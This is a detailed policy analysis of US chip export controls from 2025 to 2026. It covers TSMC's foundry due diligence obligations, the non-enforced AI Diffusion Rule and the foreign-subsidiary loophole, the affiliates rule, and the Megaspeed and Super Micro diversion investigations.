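TSMC appears to have gone further than BIS required. From 31 January, it would ship chips made at 16/14 nanometres or below to Chinese designers only if an approved outside packager handled them and TSMC had a copy of the packager's certification, according to DIGITIMES's *TSMC tightens restrictions on Chinese IC firms*. CSIS cites reports that TSMC also stopped sending chips to be packaged in China, even at plants belonging to approved companies. Under the rule, a foundry cannot rebut the presumption by packaging chips at its own plants in China, but approved packagers face no such condition.

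Caution cost TSMC some of its sales to mainland China, which one survey of forecasts, cited by Che, put at $10.4 billion for 2024, or 12 percent of its revenue. One of Che's sources said that tighter checks had also affected the Chinese AI chip start-ups Enflame, MetaX and Iluvatar Corex. No one has publicly linked those three to the Sophgo orders, but they design the kind of large chip that would fail the transistor test.

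Other Chinese designers could continue if their chips were small enough and they switched packaging companies. CSIS advised them to do this. The rule therefore moved packaging work out of China, even for chips that posed little risk.

### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents nearly all of the US industry by revenue and many foreign chip companies, asked BIS for several changes to the rule. The association had an interest in narrowing the rule because its members bear the cost, but some of its requests are practical, and BIS could grant them without weakening the control much.

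The association's broadest request was to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to be useful for training AI. This exemption would be reasonable if BIS counts the transistors in the whole package, but risky if it counts those in each die separately. A 7-nanometre die with 10 billion transistors would cover about 111 square millimetres and, at the 910B's performance density, have a TPP of about 1,070. That is below every threshold in 3A090, but two of these dies in one package would fall under 3A090.a. The association seems to have foreseen this problem, because it offered to exclude from the exemption chips with HBM or an equivalent capability, such as connections between dies.

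The association also wanted to exempt wafers that carry several customers' prototypes, up to 600 dies or 10 wafers per production run for each end user. One run of 600 dies would hardly matter compared with the 2 million or more that TSMC reportedly made for the 910B. But the proposed cap would apply separately to each run and each customer, so several shell companies could accumulate many more dies by booking repeated runs. An annual limit on the combined orders of related customers would be safer, although the foundry would have to know which customers were related.

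The case is stronger for exempting test chips that a foundry makes to check its own process. The packager sends these chips back to the foundry, so no outside customer receives them. BIS would lose little by granting this exemption if the foundry counted the chips when they returned.

Another complaint was that an approved packager must vouch for a chip before the foundry sends it the dies, when it can only describe a plan. The association asked BIS to drop this attestation for shipments to approved packagers. The packager would still face the same presumption when it shipped the finished chip, so a later check would remain. But the foundry would lose its one chance to question the plan while it still had the dies. BIS could keep both checks by accepting a provisional statement first and a final count afterward.

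Manufacturers also add "dummy" transistors, which have no function in the circuit but help them process the wafer evenly, and the association asked BIS not to count them. Excluding them would not change the quick estimate, which uses only density and area, but it could matter for borderline chips, for which BIS tells foundries to include both "active and passive" transistors. The count would be more accurate without dummies, but the foundry would need to examine the customer's layout more closely to identify them.

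The association wanted BIS to clarify that approval of a packager covers its subsidiaries. It is unclear, for example, whether ASE's approval covers its subsidiary SPIL, which is not itself on the list and allegedly packaged Samsung memory bound for China. Automatic approval would spare companies many applications, but it would also cover plants that BIS had not examined, some of them in China.

BIS expected the rule to add 375 licence applications a year, along with about 1,700 other submissions to the agency or between companies. CSIS doubts that BIS has the capacity to enforce the rule and the quota scheme it accompanied, and says that foundries carry the heaviest compliance burden. It still concludes that the two rules together closed most of the earlier loopholes. Because the quota scheme is not being enforced, that conclusion now overstates the barriers to buying finished chips, but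 it is more accurate for large dies ordered from a foundry.

### The April 2026 extension

Under the original rule, authorized status was to become temporary on 13 April 2026. From then on, a designer would also have to apply for approval, and would lose its authorized status if BIS did not approve it within 180 days of the application. Six days before the change was due, BIS postponed it to 31 December 2026.

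The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) changed only the date in the note, leaving in place the presumption, the three ways to rebut it and the 180-day limit. BIS adopted none of the industry association's exemptions. It said companies needed more time to apply and it needed more time to process the applications. It expected the extension to produce about 20 more approved designers. By extending the deadline, BIS signalled that it still considered the rule in force.

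For honest designers, the extension avoided an interruption in supply while BIS processed their applications. It also kept the easiest route open for more than eight additional months. A new company in an eligible country could still become an authorized designer without applying to BIS, as long as it gave its foundry the required information. That route became more useful in November 2026, when BIS narrowed the options for designers that were neither approved nor authorized, according to Morrison Foerster.

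The 180-day limit could favor designers that apply late if BIS applies it literally, because the period starts when a designer applies. A designer that applied on 1 June 2026 and was still waiting for an answer would lose its authorized status as soon as the deadline passed, while one that applied on 31 December would keep it until 29 June 2027. In its summary of the extension, BIS suggests that applicants may have 180 days after the deadline, which would treat them more evenly, but that is not in the text of the rule.

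## Overseas subsidiaries and the unenforced rule, May 2025 to August 2026

BIS published the much broader AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, a day before the foundry due diligence rule. The AI Diffusion Rule set quotas for AI chips and incorporated the ultimate-parent test, under which sellers need a licence to supply Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Four months later, BIS decided not to enforce the rule, and for the next year companies, lawyers and even US officials disagreed about whether the test still applied. If it did not, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could buy Nvidia's best processors without a licence.

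### How the licence requirement moved

From November 2023, the ultimate-parent test was in section 744.23 of the export regulations, which restricts sales based on the buyer and the intended use of the goods. The test applied only to sellers who knew about the buyer's parent.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced a licence requirement for sending the most powerful chips to any country, with some exceptions. BIS also removed these chips from section 744.23, presumably because a separate requirement for Chinese-owned buyers looked redundant, and left them only under the worldwide requirement in section 742.6. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the changes.

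The worldwide requirement for 3A090.a chips in the eCFR's *Regional stability* (2026) does not mention headquarters or parent companies. BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* (2025) still includes the headquarters test, but applies it only to the weaker 3A090.b chips, the computers that contain them, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

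On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, BIS said it would leave the AI Diffusion Rule unenforced and write a new rule in its place. The agency did not say what would happen to sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, points out in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that one version of the press release described BIS as "announcing" a rescission and the other described it as "initiating" one. The Commerce Department told the auditors that it had only begun the rescission and that the rule was still in the regulations.

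BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS did not formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule until November 2026.

| From | Where the requirement for the strongest chips stood | Position on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries |
|---|---|---|
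| 17 November 2023 | Section 744.23 | Licence needed if the seller knew of the Chinese parent |
| January 2025 | Section 742.6 | Licence needed for every buyer, with compliance due by 15 May |
| 13 May 2025 | Section 742.6 | BIS announced non-enforcement and did not mention subsidiaries |
| 31 May 2026 | Section 742.6 | BIS confirmed that it was enforcing the requirement |

### Whether the test had lapsed

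If a server maker received an order from Alibaba's Malaysian subsidiary in late 2025, section 744.23 covered only weaker chips, and section 742.6 contained a requirement that BIS had said it would not enforce. Bloomberg reporter Hawkins wrote in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* that some Trump administration officials and export control practitioners had concluded that sellers had not needed a licence for such an order.

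In its May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security described its non-enforcement policy as covering the AI Diffusion Rule's "new compliance requirements". The ultimate-parent test dated from 2023, so on the bureau's view the rule had only moved it to a different place in the regulations, and the non-enforcement policy did not cover it.

The regulations give BIS some support. The agency had also moved the licence requirement for shipments to China itself into the worldwide paragraph. If the press release had suspended the whole paragraph, a company could have sent Nvidia's newest processors, the Blackwell series, straight to most unlisted customers in Beijing. Hawkins reports that sellers widely understood that BIS would go on enforcing its controls on the 45 countries it had restricted since 2023, so they already accepted that part of the paragraph still applied.

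The opposite view also leads to an odd result, because a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary would have needed a licence for a weak data center chip or a stack of memory but not for the most powerful processor on the market. BIS can hardly have intended that. But sellers have to work from what BIS publishes, and for more than a year it published nothing on the point. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) calls this an "ambiguity" that the rollback created.

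People on both sides used the word "legal" loosely. The GAO concluded on 12 May 2026 that the AI Diffusion Rule "remains legally in effect" until BIS finishes repealing it. If so, sellers needed a licence for every buyer in the world, including those in Germany, and BIS had only promised not to enforce the rule. A seller that shipped to a Chinese subsidiary without a licence would have broken the regulation, and its defence would be that BIS had led it to believe nobody would object. That defence seems reasonable for a sale in January 2026, for example, but weak for any sale after the guidance.

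The auditors also decided that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items to Country Group* treats this as a procedural irregularity that changes nothing for companies following the older controls.

Another difficulty with BIS's account is that the 2023 test applied only to a seller with "knowledge" of the buyer's parent, while the worldwide requirement has no such condition. Hogan Lovells therefore warn that BIS could now penalise a seller on a strict liability basis, without proving that the seller knew. A server maker that checked its customer carefully but believed a forged ownership record would have had a good defence under the 2023 wording, but might have none under section 742.6. Baker McKenzie, however, describe the outcome as effectively a return to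 the 2023 control, so lawyers disagree about which requirement BIS has revived.

BIS probably has the better argument about what it meant. Its case is weaker on whether sellers had fair warning.

### The memo and the Sunday guidance

On 29 May 2026 an unsigned memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington. According to Hawkins's sources, people outside the administration wrote it. The memo argued that the May 2025 decision had let Chinese companies buy the most advanced chips through foreign subsidiaries and have foundries make them, and that the United States "effectively now has no restrictions" on Chinese companies' access.

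This was an exaggeration. BIS was still enforcing the licence requirement for shipments to China, and the Entity List still applied to Huawei. Nvidia and AMD also faced separate controls on sales to Chinese customers anywhere. An Nvidia official told Reuters reporters Freifeld and Potkin that the Commerce Department had imposed Nvidia's requirement by letter.

The memo's most specific allegation was that BIS had issued a written opinion in spring 2026 telling a company that it needed no licence to ship advanced chips to Chinese customers in most countries. The memo gave no evidence for this, and a BIS official told Hawkins that it was false. When asked whether BIS had confirmed the loophole in any other written communication, the official did not deny it, but said the agency was reviewing its records.

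In guidance published on 31 May, BIS said it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement for the strongest chips, even in countries that its older controls did not cover. On 17 June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) clarified that the guidance also covers computers containing these chips. The clarification mattered because data centers usually buy Nvidia's processors in servers built by other companies, which Nvidia's own letter does not bind.

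BIS said that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require "bona fide operators" of data centers to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of chips already delivered, provided they were otherwise following the rules. Without that assurance, an operator might have had to turn its servers off, since US law generally forbids anyone to use or service goods they know were exported illegally. BIS did not define a bona fide operator, and Baker McKenzie notes that the term could cover several kinds of business. BIS gave sellers no similar assurance and only referred readers to its procedure for companies that want to report their own violations.

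At least some officials believed that unlicensed sales to Chinese subsidiaries had been legal until that Sunday, according to Hawkins, but the BIS official said that any such sale had always been a violation. The administration was looking into whether companies had made such sales. An Nvidia spokesperson dismissed the loophole as a "social media story" and said the company's partners had always behaved as if it did not exist.

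Nvidia had an obvious interest in saying so, but some evidence supports the claim. Hawkins reports that companies had continued to apply for licences to ship advanced Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia, which they would not have done if they were confident that they needed none.

### The estimate of hundreds of thousands of chips

Freifeld and Potkin reported on 31 May that it was unclear how many chips had reached Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries in the year since BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. One chip industry source, whom they described as having deep supply-chain knowledge, estimated the number to be in the hundreds of thousands. They did not name the source, explain the basis of the estimate, or break it down by buyer, country or model.

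The figure soon appeared elsewhere, but apparently not from an independent source. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* attributes it to one source in the South China Morning Post, probably the same person. The article also applies the figure to servers instead of chips. If each server holds eight chips, 200,000 servers would hold 1.6 million.

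Chris McGuire, a former State Department official who works on technology and national security, wrote that Chinese companies had been buying the chips "very likely at scale". Five days later, Hawkins reported that it was unclear whether any such sales had occurred.

The other evidence is circumstantial. Tom's Hardware suggests that the loophole could explain a 366 percent increase in AI chip shipments to Malaysia, but that figure does not identify the buyers, and it cannot be converted into a number of chips without the starting figure. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, also cites a surge in orders from Southeast Asia and notes that the region was having a boom in data center construction. That boom could raise shipments without any unlicensed sales to Chinese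 subsidiaries. Some of the data centers would belong to operators with no Chinese parent, some might rent computing time to Chinese companies, and other deliveries could have been licensed.

FDD nonetheless writes that there is "clear evidence" that companies in China's military industrial base gained computing power they could not have bought at home. Its brief cites procurement documents showing that China's armed forces sought and bought Nvidia chips, but it does not connect those chips to foreign subsidiaries. FDD also reads BIS's leniency toward data centers as a sign of earlier illicit sales. That suspicion is fair, but BIS might have added the same sentence as a precaution if it was unsure what had been shipped.

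An estimate of "hundreds of thousands" of Blackwell processors implies at least about 200,000, equal to a quarter of the AI processors that SemiAnalysis forecast Huawei would ship in 2025. Each Blackwell processor is also much more powerful than one of Huawei's. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, 200,000 would have cost $6 billion. Large Chinese internet companies could afford that, but purchases on this scale would involve server makers, landlords and probably lenders, and the reports do not name one subsidiary that completed such a purchase.

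Some unlicensed sales probably took place, since the opening lasted a year, the chips were valuable, and people who knew the rules well thought such sales were lawful. The figure of "hundreds of thousands" is one anonymous person's estimate, which cannot be checked against anything published so far.

### Why foundry orders stayed in doubt

The guidance dealt with companies with a known Chinese parent. Front-company designers present themselves as having no Chinese parent, and the May 2025 decision affected their orders differently.

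Suppose a small company in Singapore with no apparent Chinese owner orders large 7-nanometre dies from TSMC. Under the foundry due diligence rule, TSMC must presume that the dies fall under 3A090.a. That classification matters only if it triggers a licence requirement, and the only general requirement that covers a Singapore customer is the worldwide one in section 742.6. BIS confirmed in its guidance that it was not enforcing this requirement for buyers that are outside the older restricted countries and have no Chinese headquarters or parent. TSMC could therefore presume that the dies were controlled and still conclude that it could ship them without a licence or any of the rule's checks.

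Saif Khan, who worked on both rules in the Biden administration, told Hawkins that BIS had not rescinded the foundry rule but had arguably nullified it by declining to enforce the framework that gave it a "crucial legal hook". McGuire similarly said on the day of the guidance that BIS had closed one loophole but left open another, through which foundries might skip the extra checks meant to catch Chinese front companies. BIS's February 2025 correction to the foundry rule fits Khan's account, because it identifies section 742.6 as where the regulations state the licence requirement for 3A090.a.

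BIS denied that this loophole existed. Its official told Hawkins that no part of the foundry rule had been rescinded and that the agency was considering further guidance. This position has some merit, because the foundry rule had its own compliance date, 31 January 2025, months before the AI Diffusion Rule's, and because BIS had extended one of the foundry rule's deadlines in April 2026, which would have been pointless if the rule were no longer in force.

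Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, also testified in July that a manufacturer would violate US controls by supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published. If Hogan Lovells is right about strict liability, the manufacturer could be in violation even if the front company deceived it.

But Kessler's answer does not fully address the objection. Supplying Huawei without a licence was already illegal when TSMC made the dies for Sophgo, and the dies still ended up in Huawei's processors. In January 2025 BIS added an obligation to make checks before shipping, and this was the obligation Khan and McGuire thought had lost its force. Warren complained that Kessler had not confirmed he was enforcing the worldwide requirement behind that obligation.

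Warren also noticed that BIS had first posted its June clarification under a file name beginning "fdd-faqs", apparently for "foundry due diligence", and later renamed the file. The document does not mention foundries. She cited a Politico article headlined "Commerce nixed tighter China guidance for chipmakers", which suggests that BIS had prepared guidance on the subject and dropped it. The file name is weak evidence by itself, since it may just be left over from an earlier draft.

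In June, the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democrat Andy Kim asked the administration in a letter to stop foundries from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas units, the Miami Herald reported. Warren's letter of 17 July more usefully requested every quarterly report and customer vetting form that foundries had filed since May 2025. A gap in those filings would be good evidence that a foundry had stopped its checks.

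On 6 August John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Kessler, worried that a foundry could treat the non-enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule as also covering the foundry rule, and could then send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks. He named no foundry that had done so. He wrote that "to our knowledge" foundries including TSMC had followed the foundry rule since it took effect, and that many companies in the industry already read it as still binding. He asked BIS for a briefing by 31 August on whether it had found any diversion caused by failure to follow the rule. The Commerce Department and TSMC did not respond to Reuters' questions about the letter.

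There is therefore a credible legal argument that foundries could have stopped checking, but no public evidence that any of them did. TSMC had particular reason to be careful because it faced a possible penalty of $1 billion or more over its work for Sophgo. A smaller foundry or a packager might have judged the risk differently.

Moolenaar proposed that BIS either issue guidance like that of 31 May, confirming that the worldwide requirement still applied to foundries' exports, or repeal the AI Diffusion Rule properly and write a separate worldwide requirement for foundries and packagers. Guidance would have been quicker, but it would have left the foundry rule dependent on a rule that BIS had publicly disowned.

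### Subsidiaries of listed companies

The Entity List restricts companies by name. A subsidiary is legally separate from its parent, so listing the parent does not automatically restrict the subsidiary. BIS therefore had to add Huawei's 152 affiliates individually.

According to procurement records reviewed by Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and export risks, Haucore bought advanced components from Western companies and sold finished products to Chinese defence organisations. Haucore is a subsidiary of China's Inspur Group, and the US had not yet restricted Haucore itself. In 2021 it supplied a laser diode to an institute of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which BIS had put on the Entity List the year before. An unlisted subsidiary could order ordinary processors in the same way, although a laser diode is not an AI chip.

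BIS tried to deal with this through the 50 percent affiliates rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025. Indirect stakes counted toward the 50 percent, as did the combined stakes of several listed companies (BIS, 2025). The rule also covered companies on a separate list of military end users, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025).

If two listed companies each own 25 percent of a business, it is restricted. The restriction also passes down a chain of companies when each owns at least half of the next. If a listed company owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 50 percent of a data center operator, both the holding company and the operator are restricted, even though the listed company's economic share of the operator is only 30 percent (0.6 × 0.5). A seller would have had to trace every significant shareholder in addition to looking up the buyer's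 name.

The rule was in force for six weeks before its suspension began on 10 November 2025. The Trump administration had agreed to suspend it as part of a trade deal with China announced on 1 November, according to Husch Blackwell's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*. When the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the suspension a year later, China prolonged several of its own suspensions by two months, including that of export controls on 16 American entities, according to Ma (2026), *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, in the state-run Global Times. Whether the rule returns after 10 January 2027 probably depends more on the trade talks than on how often listed companies buy through subsidiaries.

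For the strongest chips, the ultimate-parent test overlaps with much of the affiliates rule, but not all of it. Suppose a listed Chinese company and a Malaysian investor each own half of a data center operator in Malaysia. The affiliates rule, if BIS revived it, would clearly restrict the operator. Under the ultimate-parent test, the answer depends on whether a company can have more than one ultimate parent. Baker McKenzie writes that lawyers have been asking this since 2023, and that BIS left it open in its May 2026 guidance, which used both the singular and the plural. If the Chinese company cut its stake to 49 percent, the affiliates rule would no longer apply because of that stake alone, even if the operator had promised the Chinese company all its computing power.

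## Megaspeed and other third-country intermediaries, 2023 to 2026

A data center operator can get its money, managers and customers from China without having a Chinese parent company. Until November 2026, the US licence requirement for the strongest chips depended mainly on ownership. A server maker therefore needed a licence to supply a Malaysian subsidiary of Alibaba, but generally not to supply an independent company nearby that planned to rent every machine to Alibaba.

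The sale to the independent company would still be illegal if the server maker knew that the buyer was a front or would send the machines on to China. Ownership papers might not show either, so the seller would have to judge from the buyer's finances, staff and behaviour.

The best-documented example is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that became one of Nvidia's biggest customers in Southeast Asia. It rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, and US officials suspect it also sent some to China. Megaspeed denies smuggling chips.

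### Who ran Megaspeed

Grunewald (2026) calls Megaspeed "nominally Singaporean" in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, which brings together press reports on the company. New York Times reporters who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees and learned that most of the directors were based in China. Cheong and Liang (2026) report in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* that the office showed no signs of activity when The Straits Times visited in October 2025. They also report that Megaspeed's 2024 accounts list seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets.

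An empty head office proves little, because the technicians who maintain rented servers work where the servers are. An empty office is still odd for a company that was buying billions of dollars' worth of hardware.

Accounts conflict on the position of Alice Huang, Megaspeed's best-known executive. US prosecutors describe an unnamed "Owner-1" who gave up the post of managing director in November 2023 but allegedly "maintained a leadership role" (Farrell, 2026, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*). A person familiar with the case told Reuters that Owner-1 is Huang. She was chief executive when US agents inspected the company in June 2025, and Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025 (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026, *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*). But a lawyer for Nvidia told a White House official that she was "not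 as important" at Megaspeed as she claimed to be (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*).

The ultimate-parent test took effect in the same month that Owner-1 reportedly stepped down, which may be a coincidence. A change of manager would not have altered the test's result. If a Chinese citizen directly owns a company that is genuinely based in Singapore, the top company is still Singaporean. If most of Megaspeed's directors worked in China, a seller could more usefully have asked whether its real headquarters was in Singapore.

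### The rentals to Alibaba

Megaspeed bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald considers this generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. (BIS has required licences for some sales to such data centers since November 2026.)

Alibaba seems to have been both a customer of Megaspeed and a source of its financing. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba had lent Megaspeed money and taken Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral. Cheong and Liang traced a financing link between the two companies through units in Singapore and Malaysia.

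If a borrower fails to repay, a lender with collateral can claim the business or the proceeds of selling it. Until then, the lender does not own the business, so the loan would not by itself have given Megaspeed a Chinese parent. If Megaspeed had defaulted and Alibaba had taken over the Malaysian company, the data centers' ultimate parent would have changed, and any further delivery of controlled chips to them would have needed a licence.

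Reuters later reviewed internal Megaspeed records covering 2024 and 2025. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) carries the resulting report, which puts Megaspeed's contracts for controlled Nvidia hardware at $13.3 billion. (The larger figure in the headline is in Singapore dollars.)

The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) explains that that total covers contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, and that the records include about $300 million in agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries. One group of servers could therefore appear several times, for example in the purchase contract, the deposit and the rental agreement, so the total doesn't measure the value of the chips Megaspeed received.

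Alibaba's Singapore unit, Apex Enterprise Solutions, appears often in the Megaspeed records, with agreements for computing capacity through 2028. Its deposits came to $3.6 billion, according to *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026). That equals 78 percent of the $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers Megaspeed is known to have bought. This is only a comparison of scale, because the deposits were refundable and some may have been for systems that never arrived.

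Customers of legitimate cloud companies also pay in advance, since few start-ups can afford thousands of servers. But a customer that provides most of the purchase price, holds the business as security and reserves the computers for years carries much of the risk that an owner normally would. Grunewald writes that it looks "almost as if" Alibaba owned the chips. None of these terms counted under the ownership test.

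Chinese money may also have been involved on the supply side. The same records include an $804 million order for Nvidia's Blackwell-series GB300 systems from a supplier linked to China's Inspur Group.

The rentals have also raised military concerns. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab*, the New York Times reported that Alibaba had co-founded a laboratory with ties to China's armed forces. Alibaba dismissed the report as "groundless". Such ties would not prove that the laboratory used Megaspeed's computers.

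### The disputed chip count

The smuggling suspicion concerns where the chips physically are. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, in servers worth at least $4.6 billion. In late 2025, Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request. According to Grunewald, Nvidia found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000.

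The missing chips were 37 percent of the total. At the average price of about $34,000 a chip, they were worth roughly $1.7 billion.

Nvidia later said it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it gave no number. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further and said that Nvidia had "counted every one". Nvidia could reasonably say it had found substantially all of the chips even if 2 percent of them, or more than 2,700, were still missing.

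Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data center operators. Bloomberg also reported that two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. This casts doubt on Nvidia's account, although the servers could have been moved after the visit, or Megaspeed could have rented space through another company without the operator knowing whose servers they were.

If the 50,000 chips were in warehouses, Megaspeed was earning no cloud revenue from them, and AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear. The company may have been unable to find enough buildings with sufficient electricity, which is a common problem in the industry. But it could also have been waiting for a chance to send the $1.7 billion of idle hardware elsewhere.

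A count can also be wrong if the inspector does not check each machine. In a related case, described below, prosecutors allege that defendants set up non-working "dummy" servers to pass inspections after the real ones had left. A reliable audit would compare serial numbers with Nvidia's sales records, switch the machines on, and cover all the sites at about the same time, so that nobody could move a server between sites and have it counted twice. Nvidia has not said publicly whether it took these steps. Even a perfect count in late 2025 could not establish where the chips went afterwards.

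The other evidence of smuggling comes mostly from unnamed people. People familiar with a related Chinese company told The Information that Megaspeed either rented its chips out from Southeast Asia or shipped them to China. Two people who know Alice Huang told the same publication that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips to China through Chinese companies, and that the shipments were worth at least $7.5 billion. Some of those chips may have been Megaspeed's, but nobody has established how many, so the 240,000 cannot be added to the 136,000 or treated as an estimate of what Megaspeed smuggled.

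Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cut-off, according to Stanciuc. Some of these could have been orders already on their way through server makers, and others might have come through resellers that were not following Nvidia's list or did not know who the final customer was. Jensen Huang testified to the Senate in December 2026 that any diversion probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*).

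He also told Congress that he had seen no evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips. But Nvidia delayed its quarterly financial report the same week because it was examining possible export control violations, as The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) notes.

There is good evidence that Megaspeed rented large numbers of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. The chip count is much weaker evidence that Megaspeed also smuggled some, because it depends on 50,000 chips being missing, and Nvidia says it has found most of them. Nvidia has an interest in the chips being accounted for, and it could settle much of the dispute by publishing how many were at each site.

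### The US and Singaporean investigations

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce and Justice departments took the unusual step of describing an open investigation. Their *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice On Megaspeed* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026) says that Commerce opened an inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring possible chip diversion. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June, and that same month BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in what had become a criminal investigation.

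The departments gave no figure for missing chips and did not say that any had reached China. They promised to act on any criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

Singapore had opened its own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations connected with server purchases. Its government says its inquiry into Alice Huang was unrelated to espionage. A false declaration to a supplier can be an offence under Singapore law even if the servers never go to China, so a conviction there would not necessarily establish a breach of US export controls. Singapore asked the US for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

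The case became widely known in November 2026, when Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. US officials suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. The relationship matters to the investigation mainly because Nvidia contacted the investigators. According to a New York Times report summarised by Public Trust Tracker, Nvidia's general counsel emailed BIS investigators in August 2025 and said that Kessler, the agency's head, had given permission. The investigators declined to meet, and Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book".

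Commerce later paused its work at the Justice Department's request, the newspaper's unnamed sources said. The order of events could suggest that Nvidia's intervention slowed the case, but it is also normal to hand an inquiry to criminal prosecutors when it becomes more serious. The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law, according to *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026).

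The delay has also caused a dispute within the administration. AFP's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about Megaspeed. Commerce says it has enforced its rules aggressively.

BIS, which opened its inquiry in 2024, added Megaspeed and Apex to the Entity List that month. Alibaba says that Apex "never diverted" restricted chips and that it will fight the listing (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*). Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) reports that the rule covers seven companies and that BIS will review licence applications for them with a presumption of denial.

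A seller now needs a licence to supply Megaspeed, whoever owns it. It is less clear whether supplying its subsidiaries requires one, because BIS has suspended the rule that would have restricted them automatically. If the rule that listed Megaspeed and Apex covers seven companies, at most five of them can be Megaspeed subsidiaries. Megaspeed had seven subsidiaries in 2024, so at least two are not on the list if the group has not changed since.

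### The Super Micro prosecution

The first criminal charges connected with Megaspeed came on 8 December 2026, in a case that had begun in March. That month, prosecutors in Manhattan charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the California server maker Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a former sales manager there, and the broker Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. The prosecutors alleged that the three had conspired to divert about $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers containing Nvidia chips to China. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the alleged scheme began around 2024 and used a Southeast Asian company to hide the Chinese customers.

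The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) named a new defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company. Prosecutors allege that Shao paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers, coordinated their shipment to China, and used his own companies to hide who the orders were for. They say the customers included a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military.

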